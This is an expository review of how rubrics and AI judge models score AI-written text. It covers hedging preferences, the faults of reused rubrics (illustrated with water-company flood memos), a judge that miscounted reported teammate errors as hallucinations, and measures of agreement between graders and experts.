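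Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers rewarded caution. They had language models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. The models added almost no unsupported qualifications when told only to polish the text, but many when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra added the most. Two AI reviewers gave these cautious revisions higher scores than the polished ones. When another model then deleted only the unsupported qualifications, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10.

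Two doctoral students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's changes to the authors' claims were often more useful. Both students found that 20 of the claims it changed were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and that all 20 changes were warranted.

The two studies' results are compatible if AI reviewers respond differently to different kinds of caution. The hedged papers in the first study used vague softeners throughout, such as "appears to" and "tend to". Many of the qualifications in the second study named a specific conclusion that the results did not establish, which may have looked like careful reasoning. The second study's AI reviewers saw only one paragraph at a time, so they could not tell when a qualification repeated something elsewhere in the paper. Some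 of the drop after the deletions may reflect lost content, since the drop was larger when more words were removed.

The way judge models are prompted also affects how much a confident tone sways them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer sound more confident shifted the probability of a verdict by 0 to 2 percentage points with one prompting method and by 8 to 14 points with another.

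### Do readers dislike hedging?

A grader that marks hedges down may only be reflecting people's preference for confident prose, and Liao and colleagues offer some support for this. Four doctoral students read 20 paragraphs revised by GPT-6 Astra, each seeing either the polished or the cautious version. On a seven-point scale, they rated the cautious versions 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for effort. They also thought the authors sounded less certain, but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. These readers may have been objecting to padding, since most of the added qualifications that the other students had checked were redundant.

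Even if readers do prefer confident prose, their preference reflects how they experience the text, not whether the evidence justifies that confidence. A councillor may enjoy reading that the wetland "will substantially lower" flood peaks, but the simulation still shows a reduction of only a few centimetres in most storms.

Graders can measure how confident a text sounds. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared several judge models and prompts with people's ratings of how decisive 800 texts sounded, then chose the combination that best matched those ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a group of language models to turn wording into a confidence score, with human ratings of common phrases as a reference. Neither score measures whether the confidence is justified, which requires a separate check of the evidence or of whether the answer was correct.

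People also seem to make good use of hedges when the hedges fall on wrong statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants could accept or reject statements from an AI system. When the researchers added hedges only to the system's wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly. When the system placed the hedges itself, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and the hedges had no significant effect on what people accepted.

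## What goes wrong when a rubric is reused for a different purpose

E-rater's weights worked for student essays but produced scores that were too high for AI essays. A whole rubric can fail in the same way when a team reuses it for a different evaluation, because its criteria and weights were chosen for the original kind of work.

### From customer alerts to council memos

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to send customers short alerts about burst pipes. The facts come straight from the company's maintenance database, so the team running the system has little reason to check accuracy. The team cares about the cost of sending thousands of alerts a day, and it knows that customers stop reading after two lines and complain when messages sound robotic. Its rubric therefore has three criteria: efficiency (a process measure based on time and tokens), brevity and absence of machine style.

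The team then looks for the weights that best predict customer satisfaction and settles on 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A criterion for accuracy would have made no difference at this stage, because nearly every alert is accurate and would have received the same score.

A year later, the company asks the same system to write memos advising town councils on flood risk. The team has no rubric for memos, so it reuses the one for alerts, which runs without changes because any text has a length and a style. The results page still labels the total "quality", which for alerts meant "cheap to send and likely to be read". A council officer who sees a quality score of 8.6 will probably assume the advice is sound. A technical check of the grader would find nothing wrong, because the grading and the arithmetic work as before.

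### Four kinds of fault

An inherited rubric can differ from an expert's judgment in four ways, which are easiest to see if both are weighted sums. If a text scores *xᵢ* on criterion *i*, the expert gives that criterion a weight of *vᵢ*, and the inherited rubric gives it *wᵢ*, then

expert score = sum of *vᵢ* × *xᵢ*

inherited score = sum of *wᵢ* × *xᵢ*

| Fault | Weights | Example in a flood memo |
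|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | *v* is positive, *w* is zero | Getting the flood frequency wrong costs nothing |
| Irrelevant criterion | *v* is zero, *w* is positive | A memo gains points because the system used fewer tokens |
| Wrong weight | Both are positive but far apart | Brevity helps busy councillors a little but makes up 30 percent of the score |
| Reversed sign | *v* is positive, *w* is negative | Covering every major risk loses points as a sign of machine writing |

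Missing and irrelevant criteria are Messick's two threats to validity. Wrong weights and reversed signs are harder to spot by comparing lists of criteria, because the same quality appears on both lists. A reversed sign is especially harmful if developers use the scores in training, because improving that quality in a way an expert would welcome lowers the reward.

The number of criteria is also a poor guide to a rubric's quality. Aich and colleagues found that rubrics with misspecified criteria were no shorter than sound ones but scored far lower on content validity, a measure of how essential and relevant the criteria are. Redundant rubrics had an average of 7.3 extra criteria, but their content validity was intact.

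### Two memos

The water company's system writes two memos for the same council. Experts and the automated grader score them from 0 to 10 on their own criteria:

| Criterion | Expert weight | Inherited weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | none | 9 | 6 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | none | 9 | 4 |
| Hedging | 0.2 | none | 8 | 3 |
| Register | 0.1 | none | 8 | 6 |
| Efficiency | none | 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
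| Brevity | none | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Absence of machine style | none | 0.4 | 5 | 8 |

The experts clearly prefer memo A:

- Memo A: (0.4 × 9) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 8) + (0.1 × 8) = 8.7
- Memo B: (0.4 × 6) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 6) = 4.8

The inherited rubric puts memo B well ahead:

- Memo A: (0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.4 × 5) = 4.1
- Memo B: (0.3 × 9) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.4 × 8) = 8.6

Perfectly consistent grading would not help, and neither would a more capable judge model, because memo B really is shorter, cheaper and less machine-like.

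Memo B scores higher on all three inherited criteria, so it would win with any positive weights. The team has to add the missing criteria. If it blended the two rubrics, memo A would come out ahead only if the experts' criteria made up more than about 54 percent of the total weight.

These memos are an extreme case. In a batch where the short memos were also the accurate ones, the old rubric would often pick the right memo, so its fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

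### When good writing counts as a sign of AI

"Absence of machine style" sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how someone defines machine style. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared ways of telling AI-written text from human writing. One of them was a rubric for GPT-4o mini, which scored each text from 0 (strongly human) to 10 (strongly AI) on seven dimensions:

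| Dimension | Signs of a machine | How an expert might see them in a memo |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging or formulaic language | "Certainly", numbered sections, safe generalisations | Accurate hedges are a strength, stock phrases a weakness |
| Completeness | Covering every sub-angle, even unasked | Usually a strength, unless it becomes padding |
| Personal voice | Few opinions, errors, tangents or signs of emotion | A strength |
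| Lexical uniformity | A perfectly consistent register | A strength |
| Structural neatness | A clear structure or logical flow | A strength |
| Response fit | A direct and precise answer | A strength |
| Formulaic tells | Restating the question, a tidy closing | A minor weakness |

Baidya and colleagues built this rubric to detect authorship, and it did that fairly well. In tests on 200 texts from each of two collections, GPT-4o mini reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.91. Most of the human texts came from a Reddit forum where people answer questions in everyday language, so a precise, well-organised answer in an even tone was a reasonable clue that a machine wrote it. But a hydrologist's memo should have those same features whether a person or a machine wrote it.

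If the rubric were used to measure quality, several criteria would count in the wrong direction. The final score is ten times the average of the seven criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lower score means the work looks more human. If a memo's writer strayed from the question and its score for response fit fell from 9 to 2, the final score would drop by ten points. Adding a few errors and tangents would also make the memo look more human.

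The rubric is less clear about hedging. It lists hedging as a sign of machine writing, but none of its examples expresses real uncertainty, and one of them, "certainly", expresses confidence. A judge model would penalise accurate hedges if it followed the label, but might not if it followed the examples. The researchers' prompt for another model, Qwen2.5-14B, instead treats a confident tone that "lacks uncertainty" as the sign of machine writing. So even for detecting authorship, it was unsettled whether hedging suggests a human or a machine writer.

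Another team has reused the GPT-4o mini rubric. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained small judge models to check single steps in an AI agent's work. They copied the text of the rubric's seven dimensions almost word for word into a criterion called "AI-ness", but changed what the score meant. The original score rose with signs of AI, whereas the new one is 1 if a text reads as human-written and 0 if it has AI characteristics. The correct labels also now come from a majority vote of five language models on whether the text reads as AI-generated, instead of depending on who wrote it.

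Without training, leading models did worse on AI-ness than on any of the other five criteria, which included hallucination and criminal content. GPT 5.6 had a macro-F1 of 35.9 out of 100 on AI-ness and at least 72.5 on each of the others. The two labels were equally common, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would have scored about 33. The models may have done poorly because the new prompt requires a 0 whenever a text has AI characteristics, and almost any clear, direct answer has some of the characteristics listed.

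Training raised the small model's score on AI-ness from 64.0 to 74.2, bringing it closer to the five models' impression of what sounds like AI. That impression isn't evidence of who wrote a text or how good it is, and Zangooei and colleagues did not present AI-ness as a measure of quality. But if a developer used AI-ness to decide which steps an agent may keep, a precise and complete answer could fail because of those qualities.

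### When reporting an error counts as making one

A change in the kind of work being judged can also reverse whether a high score on a criterion is good or bad. Researchers often measure hallucination, meaning false statements by a language model, by giving a judge model some facts and counting how many of them a text contradicts. This usually works for text by a single model, because a wrong value is normally the model's own claim. It can fail when several agents collaborate and discuss one another's mistakes.

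*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a failure in an earlier version of the same study. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, while in others each agent received everything the others wrote. The first version, published in June 2026, reported that sharing messages raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658 and described this as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others.

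The current version no longer includes that claim. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. A judge model told to flag any incompatible statement will count this as a contradiction because the sentence mentions the wrong city, even though the planner has the right one.

The trials behind the June version had saved only the judge model's summaries, so nobody could check how often this had happened. Rodrigues instead re-scored the outputs of a later, unpublished version of the experiment, which had shown a similar increase. Three judge models from different companies labelled each of six facts according to whether the agent asserted a wrong value as its own or only reported it as someone else's. This splits the original measure into two parts:

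rate of mentions = rate of assertions + rate of reports

| Measure | No messages | All messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's hallucination rate | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges: wrong values mentioned | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges: reported as another's claim | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges: asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

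The entire increase comes from outputs that attributed the wrong city to another source. Of 50 outputs by the planner and the third agent, which advises on weather and dining, 49 did this, and none asserted the wrong city themselves. When the new judges counted every mention, they also found most of the original increase, so replacing the judge model without changing the question would have led to much the same mistake.

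The wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport, and the planner and adviser wrote five of the eight outputs scored in each trial. If both always reported the wrong values without adopting them, the rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8 = 0.208, the most this effect could add. The observed rise from such reports was 0.204.

The claim that sharing messages never spreads errors is less certain. The 95 percent interval for the change in assertions runs from −0.046 to +0.004, but only ten trials had shared messages, and no human has checked the labels. In a newer set of 40 trials per condition, assertions fell by 0.051 when two Claude judge models had to agree and rose by 0.016 when either one was enough. The agents' instructions also told them to point out conflicts, but reports still increased without that request.

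A grader that counts every mention of a false claim as an error would score an agent that ignored its colleagues' errors higher than one that exposed them. It could also mark down a flood memo for saying, "The county's old map puts the hospital outside the flood zone, but newer measurements put it inside." A hydrologist would want a sentence like that, since it repeats the false claim only to correct it.

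### Borrowing from other rubrics

Some systems reuse rubrics more selectively, by having a language model write a new rubric for each task with old ones as examples. This can still bring in the wrong criteria. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) give the example of a request for a hotel room costing no more than $300 for two nights, including taxes and fees. The most similar old request is for a family hotel at up to $300 a night, and its rubric limits the nightly rate. If the new rubric copies that limit, a room costing $600 before tax for the two nights could pass.

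The new rubric needs a check from a rubric on a different subject. A rubric for a restaurant booking requires the total to include a mandatory service charge, and the new rubric can reuse the general requirement that a total include every charge. Two tasks on the same subject may need different checks, as an alert and a memo about the same river do.

Deng and colleagues tested this kind of borrowing with two benchmarks. RubricBench, which others have used to compare human-written and generated rubrics, covers general tasks such as chat, coding and science questions. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with rubrics by 262 physicians from 60 countries. For each new health conversation, a language model wrote a rubric with the help of old rubrics from one benchmark or the other. The researchers then made two comparisons:

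- Match with physicians' rubrics (F1): a score that combines the share of generated criteria found in the physicians' rubric with the share of the physicians' criteria that the generated rubric covers.
- Better answer preferred: how often a judge model using the generated rubric gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score. Ties count as failures, so guessing would not necessarily reach 50 percent.

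| Old rubrics supplied | Match, from HealthBench | Match, from RubricBench | Better answer preferred, from HealthBench | Better answer preferred, from RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 19.0% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Rubrics from similar tasks | 25.5% | 17.8% | 47.6% | 44.8% |
| Similar single criteria | 21.9% | 17.9% | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| RubricDuo | 25.6% | 20.4% | 52.0% | 47.9% |

The first row used no old rubrics, so the small differences between its columns are just variation between runs. RubricDuo, the researchers' own method, groups old criteria by the general requirement behind them, as in the hotel example.

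Rubrics from similar health conversations raised the match by almost seven points, while rubrics from similar general tasks lowered it by about one. This is probably because the physicians' criteria are often clinical, and a rubric for a coding or chat task has nothing like them.

Borrowing from general tasks still helped the judge model prefer the better answer more often with two of the three methods in the table. RubricDuo gained 6.5 points this way, about half of what it gained from HealthBench's own rubrics. The physicians' rubrics reached only 56.1 percent on the same test, so a generated rubric can miss most of their criteria and still come fairly close to them at separating good answers from bad. But the test used pairs of answers already labelled good and bad, and an answer could beat a bad one while leaving out a warning that a physician would consider essential.

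### The same purpose in another country

A rubric may need changes even when its purpose stays the same. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examined whether HealthBench would work for Japanese healthcare. Only about 17 percent of the conversations contained something that did not fit Japan, but most of the criteria did not fit as written:

| Did the criterion apply in Japan? | Number | Share |
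|---|---|---|
| Yes, directly | 1,956 | 39.1% |
| Yes, with adjustment | 2,855 | 57.1% |
| No | 189 | 3.8% |

A team that checked only the conversations would have missed most of the problem. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a later adaptation reviewed by clinicians, lists the kinds of details that have to change, including emergency numbers, insurance rules, approved drugs and doses, vaccination schedules and the thresholds for stages of high blood pressure. A criterion that required the American emergency number, 911, would fail an answer that correctly told a patient in Tokyo to call 119, even though the general requirement to tell the patient how to get urgent help still applies.

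Some changes, such as switching the judge model, matter much less. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) developed a bank of criteria with one judge model and then used it with four others on the same benchmark, for the same kind of work and the same decision. Average accuracy across all five models was 80.6 percent, compared with about 57 percent for each of two baselines.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports similar stability when one rubric covered seven closely related kinds of emotional-support conversation. The ranking of four OpenAI models hardly changed from one kind to another, with a rank correlation of 0.943, and the ranking of three Anthropic models did not change at all. This evidence is limited because three models can be ranked in only six ways, and larger models from one company tend to beat smaller ones at most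 things. A stable ranking also doesn't show that experts in each area would have agreed with it.

### What teachers saw in lesson activities

A rubric can also suit the work in general but leave out what the work's readers value most. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had three AI systems write maths and science activities for secondary schools. The first used a single simple prompt, the second passed the work through a sequence of specialised agents, and the third had several agents draft activities and discuss them.

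Twenty teachers rated the results with four criteria adapted from Quality Matters, an established set of standards for school courses. The criteria covered whether an activity served its learning goals, encouraged active learning, and clearly stated what it expected of teachers and students. A judge model, scoring with the same rubric, assessed the activities too. These are the average totals out of 11 for activities from one version of the systems, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

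| System | Teachers | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.55 | 10.2 |
| Sequence of agents | 9.05 | 10.1 |
| Agents in discussion | 10.05 | 10.6 |

The differences are small, and the teachers' totals showed no clear effect. The teachers expressed much clearer preferences in their written comments. They called the third system's ideas "fantastic" and "so creative", liked an urban-planning theme that made geometry meaningful, and appreciated its ready-made worksheets. They found the second system's activities well structured but sometimes generic. None of the four criteria covers originality or how much preparation an activity saves, so these strengths had little effect on the score.

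Active learning was the only criterion on which the teachers' ratings differed significantly between systems, but the judge model gave every activity full marks for it. It also gave every activity full marks for serving the learning goals. Its scores on these two criteria therefore cannot help anyone choose between activities, however important the criteria are.

Wang and colleagues conclude that standard rubrics may fail to capture what experienced teachers mean by quality. This is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The teachers agreed on scores at close to chance level (Fleiss' kappa of −0.016), so the small differences might reflect a lack of shared standards as much as a fault in the rubric. Kappa can also be low simply because most scores are high. The rubric was at least somewhat sensitive, since the teachers and the judge model ranked the three systems in the same order.

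The researchers also wrote a longer rubric, with 17 criteria, specifically for judging learning activities. The judge model again gave nearly everything high marks, with averages between 65.5 and 67.8 points for all the systems and models tested, so reuse cannot be the whole explanation. A lenient judge model, or criteria that any competent activity would meet, could hide the same differences even with a new rubric.

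### Why people reuse rubrics anyway

The most obvious reason to reuse a rubric is to save money and expert time. Few teams could recruit 262 physicians, and Deng and colleagues point out that writing a rubric for every task takes substantial expert effort. Published rubrics are often free and ready to use. Zangooei and colleagues borrowed the text for all six of their criteria, four of them from one open-source collection, which let them concentrate on how to train a judge model.

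Another good reason to reuse a rubric is to compare results. If a company changes its rubric every year, it can't tell whether its system has improved. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* compares scores on the Japanese version of HealthBench with the original English results, which would be impossible with an unrelated set of criteria. But the comparison is only reliable if the criteria suit both settings. If a model scores lower in Japanese, it may have given worse advice, or it may have given advice that was good for Japan but earned no points under the American criteria. Adapting the criteria solves that problem, but the two scores then come from different tests.

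An established rubric also comes with a record of past checks. *JHealthBench-L* starts from HealthBench partly because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for specific cases, and that work remains useful after translation. But the record is evidence about the original use. Under American testing rules quoted in the California State Personnel Board's selection manual, anyone who uses a test in a way that hasn't been validated is responsible for justifying the new use and, if necessary, collecting new evidence.

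*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that benchmark creators often took tasks from existing sources without adjusting them to represent what the new benchmark was supposed to measure. An unsuitable measure can also look safe because it is popular. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns reviewers that a widely used metric is not necessarily valid in a given context.

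Some of the new evidence is cheap to collect. Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 outputs with 5,757 calls to judge models, for a total of $2.71. Getting people to check the labels is slower. Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for a human annotator, who had not yet labelled them when the paper appeared.

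## How to tell a construct gap from ordinary disagreement

Suppose an automated grader's scores for flood memos only roughly match a hydrologist's. The mismatch may reflect a construct gap, a systematic difference between what the score measures and what its users think it measures. Or it may be ordinary disagreement, with a second hydrologist's scores matching the first's about as closely as the grader's do. To tell which, an evaluator needs a suitable measure of agreement and an estimate of how well experts agree with one another.

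### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one verdict is very common. Suppose the hydrologist and the grader each pass 90 of 100 memos:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist passes | 82 | 8 |
| Hydrologist fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 percent of the memos. But if each had chosen 90 memos to pass at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 percent, since (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

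kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is close to the chance level of 0. The low value makes sense, because the grader passed eight of the ten memos that the hydrologist failed. If both had passed half of the memos, the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappas from sets with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

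Correlation suits scores on a scale. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how similarly they rank the work. Neither requires the scores to match. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a paralegal who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge model rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are perfect, but the paralegal would accept three summaries and the judge model none.

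Lyu and Thompson found something similar when they compared 33 setups of judge models with 4,501 ratings by workers of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. In 25 of the setups, the judge model ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the worker at least 60 percent of the time, with ties counted as half right. But the share of responses rated acceptable ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent across the setups, compared with 61.1 percent for the workers. Even a model whose average score is close to the workers' can have a different pass rate. GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, yet it accepted 17.3 percentage points more of the responses, because many of its scores fell close to the pass mark.

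### A second expert as the benchmark

Experts don't always agree with each other, so a fair test of a grader is whether it matches an expert as well as a second expert does, on the same work and by the same measure. In GDPval, for example, agreement with an expert was about 66 percent for the grader and 71 percent for a second expert. If a grader falls well short of the second expert, the experts share a standard that the grader does not apply.

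Some graders pass this test. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected 1,100 questions about law and finance, with rubrics written by professionals in those fields. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judge models marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The table shows how well each judge model matched the experts, and how well the experts matched each other:

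| Compared with an expert | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI models scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so they performed about as well as the expert overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored somewhat lower on both.

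### Agreeing on a criterion and agreeing on quality

The PRBench figures are about whether an answer met a given criterion. The professionals were told to make each criterion objective, self-contained and limited to one point, which makes agreement easier. Independent experts separately reviewed the criteria themselves, and Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9 percent agreement that the criteria were valid.

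Neither result shows that the total score reflects an expert's opinion of the whole answer, because the weights could still be wrong. Two hydrologists would agree with a grader that the flood briefing exceeds 900 words, but they could still reject a total that deducts a quarter of the marks for it.

Overall quality is usually harder to agree on. In *Into the Unknown*, the grader matched the scientists much less often on overall quality than on their stated goals. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested overall judgments more directly by asking 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI to choose the better of two research reports written by an AI system. Five people judged each of ten pairs, using the same criteria as the judge model, GPT-5.5. The judge model agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two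 experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. The model also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. A comparison between two experts reflects both people's personal preferences, whereas a grader close to the consensus adds fewer of its own. Disagreement among the experts also limits how often a grader can agree with them. Five experts judged each pair and agreed with one another 58 percent of the time, so even a grader that always sided with the majority could have agreed with individual experts at most 78 percent of the time.

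The result is encouraging but imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the judge model's agreement with the experts runs from 54 to 80 percent, which includes the experts' 58 percent agreement with each other. That 58 percent is a weak benchmark, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The experts had little shared standard, so the study is better evidence that the judge model agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with each other than that it recognised good research.

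### Correcting for unreliable scores

When the scores are on a scale, evaluators can estimate how much of a low correlation comes from noise. The correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, appears in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) in its usual form:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

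For the flood memos, the experts' reliability would be the correlation between two hydrologists who scored the same memos independently. The grader's would be the correlation between two of its runs. Suppose these are 0.60 and 0.90. The square root of 0.60 × 0.90 is about 0.735, so:

| Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 ÷ 0.735 = 0.95 | Noise explains most of the disagreement |
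| 0.45 | 0.45 ÷ 0.735 = 0.61 | A substantial gap remains |

The divisor, 0.735, is also the highest correlation to expect from scores this noisy, even if the hydrologists and the grader were measuring the same quality. An observed 0.70 is close to that limit. In the other case, the grader is probably scoring something that overlaps with the experts' idea of quality but differs from it in important ways.

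Unreliable ratings can put a very low limit on how well a grader can correlate with them. When Lyu and Thompson averaged their workers' ratings by occupation, the averages had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Even a perfectly consistent grader that measured the right thing would have a correlation of about √0.093, or 0.30, with those averages. A correlation of 0.25 would look like a failure but could be close to the best possible.

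The correction's main assumption is that errors in the two sets of scores are random and unrelated. If the hydrologist and the grader both give higher scores for tidy formatting, that shared tendency raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. A corrected value of 0.95 therefore means that the two sets of scores reflect nearly the same thing, but that thing may not be the soundness of the analysis.

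The correction also requires the right reliabilities. If the evaluator had one hydrologist score the memos twice and got a reliability of 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.70 would rise only to 0.78, and the apparent gap would still include ordinary differences between hydrologists. Setting a reliability too low makes the gap look too small. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that underestimated reliabilities from short questionnaires inflated the corrected correlations. If the evaluator in the flood case put the experts' reliability at 0.40 instead of 0.60, an observed 0.45 would be corrected to 0.75 instead of 0.61, which would hide much of the gap.

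Reliability depends on the work as well as on the person or system scoring it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. A common reliability statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would have received almost the same low value, so the statistic did not measure the judge model's own consistency.

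In simulations with the judge model's actual error rate of 4.72 percent, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. When the answers are about equally good, small errors can change their ranking. An evaluator should therefore estimate reliability on the same memos used for the correlation, or on a set with a similar range of quality.

Small samples and low reliabilities can push a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For a peer-review task in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, this happened in 42 percent of resamples under one method of estimating the reliabilities. Results like that call for more data. Publishing the observed correlation and both reliabilities alongside the corrected figure also lets readers check how much the correction contributed. The formula applies only to correlations,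 so percentages and kappas still need a direct comparison with a second expert.

### What healthcare studies found

Many studies report how well a grader matched experts without saying how well the experts matched one another. Their results are hard to interpret, as a review of healthcare research illustrates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, examined 134 studies that used judge models, and summarised the agreement with human experts for those that reported one of three common measures:

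| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows cover different groups of studies, so the medians do not show how the three measures would compare on the same data. One study that reported two of the measures found 80 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. By the formula for kappa, chance alone would have produced about 51 percent agreement.

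Whether a correlation of 0.69 between expert and rubric scores is good depends on how reliable the experts' scores are. With the reliabilities from the flood example, 0.60 for the experts and 0.90 for the rubric, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to 0.94, leaving little sign of a construct gap. If the experts' reliability were also 0.90, the corrected correlation would be 0.77, and noise could not explain why it still fell short of 1.

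Correlations tended to be lower for open-ended work. GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counselling responses scored for five subjective aspects of safety, while GPT-4 reached 0.92 on a test modelled on clinical-skills exams. This may be partly because experts agree less about counselling. But the highest correlation, 0.94, was for one part of a rubric on psychosocial safety.

Measured agreement can depend more on which human reference is used than on the task. In one study, a judge model agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority in only 51 percent. When experts disagree, almost any verdict will match one of them, so matching at least one expert gets easier as the panel grows.

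### When judge models agree with one another

Some evaluators check whether several judge models agree instead of consulting experts. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether this agreement is a safe substitute. Five judge models and three people rated 1,182 AI answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Task quality, which covers whether an answer met checkable requirements, was the only rubric the researchers classed as objective.

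The first three columns of figures are average correlations between two raters. The last column estimates how closely the judge models' shared standard matches the people's. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report this estimate. It comes from applying the correction for unreliability to their figures, using the correlation between two people as the people's reliability and the correlation between two judge models as the models' reliability.

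| Rubric | Two people | Two judge models | A judge model and a person | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On every rubric, the judge models agreed with one another more than with people. The gap with human agreement was widest on the two subjective rubrics, where a judge model's correlation with a person was 58 and 66 percent of the correlation between two people, compared with 88 percent on task quality. On those two rubrics, the judge models were about as consistent with one another as people were, but they seem to have shared a standard different from the one people used.

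A slightly different comparison would have hidden the gap on task quality. When Mukherjee and colleagues correlated the judge models with the average of all three people, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people. The rise came from averaging the three ratings, which cancels some of the noise in each. The standard formula for the reliability of an average predicts a rise of exactly this size. To make a fair comparison, the researchers also held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge models with the average of the other two.

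By this test, averaging the scores of two judge models was enough to match people on task quality. On the subjective rubrics, the average of all five models did worse than the held-out person, and extrapolation suggested that adding more models of the same kind would never close the gap. Averaging cannot remove errors that the models share, just as repeated grading by one model cannot remove the errors it makes every time.

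*RoPoLL* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about large panels. Its 13 judge models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. The paper estimates how many independent judges an unlimited panel is worth by dividing 1 by this correlation, which gives only about 2 at 0.49 and 1.4 at 0.71. This estimate may be too low, because judge models also correlate when they all correctly recognise good work.

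Mukherjee and colleagues' results may not carry over directly to professional reports. The raters were not reviewing work in their own professions, and the study included only one objective rubric. The difference between the two kinds of agreement also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

### When a high score proves little

Even strong agreement with people can be misleading if a shortcut can produce it. Developers often check judge models against public sets of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled "better". Chen and colleagues, who also devised the test of invariance and sensitivity, examined whether a simple program could reproduce these labels using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. They trained the program on part of each set and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

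| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

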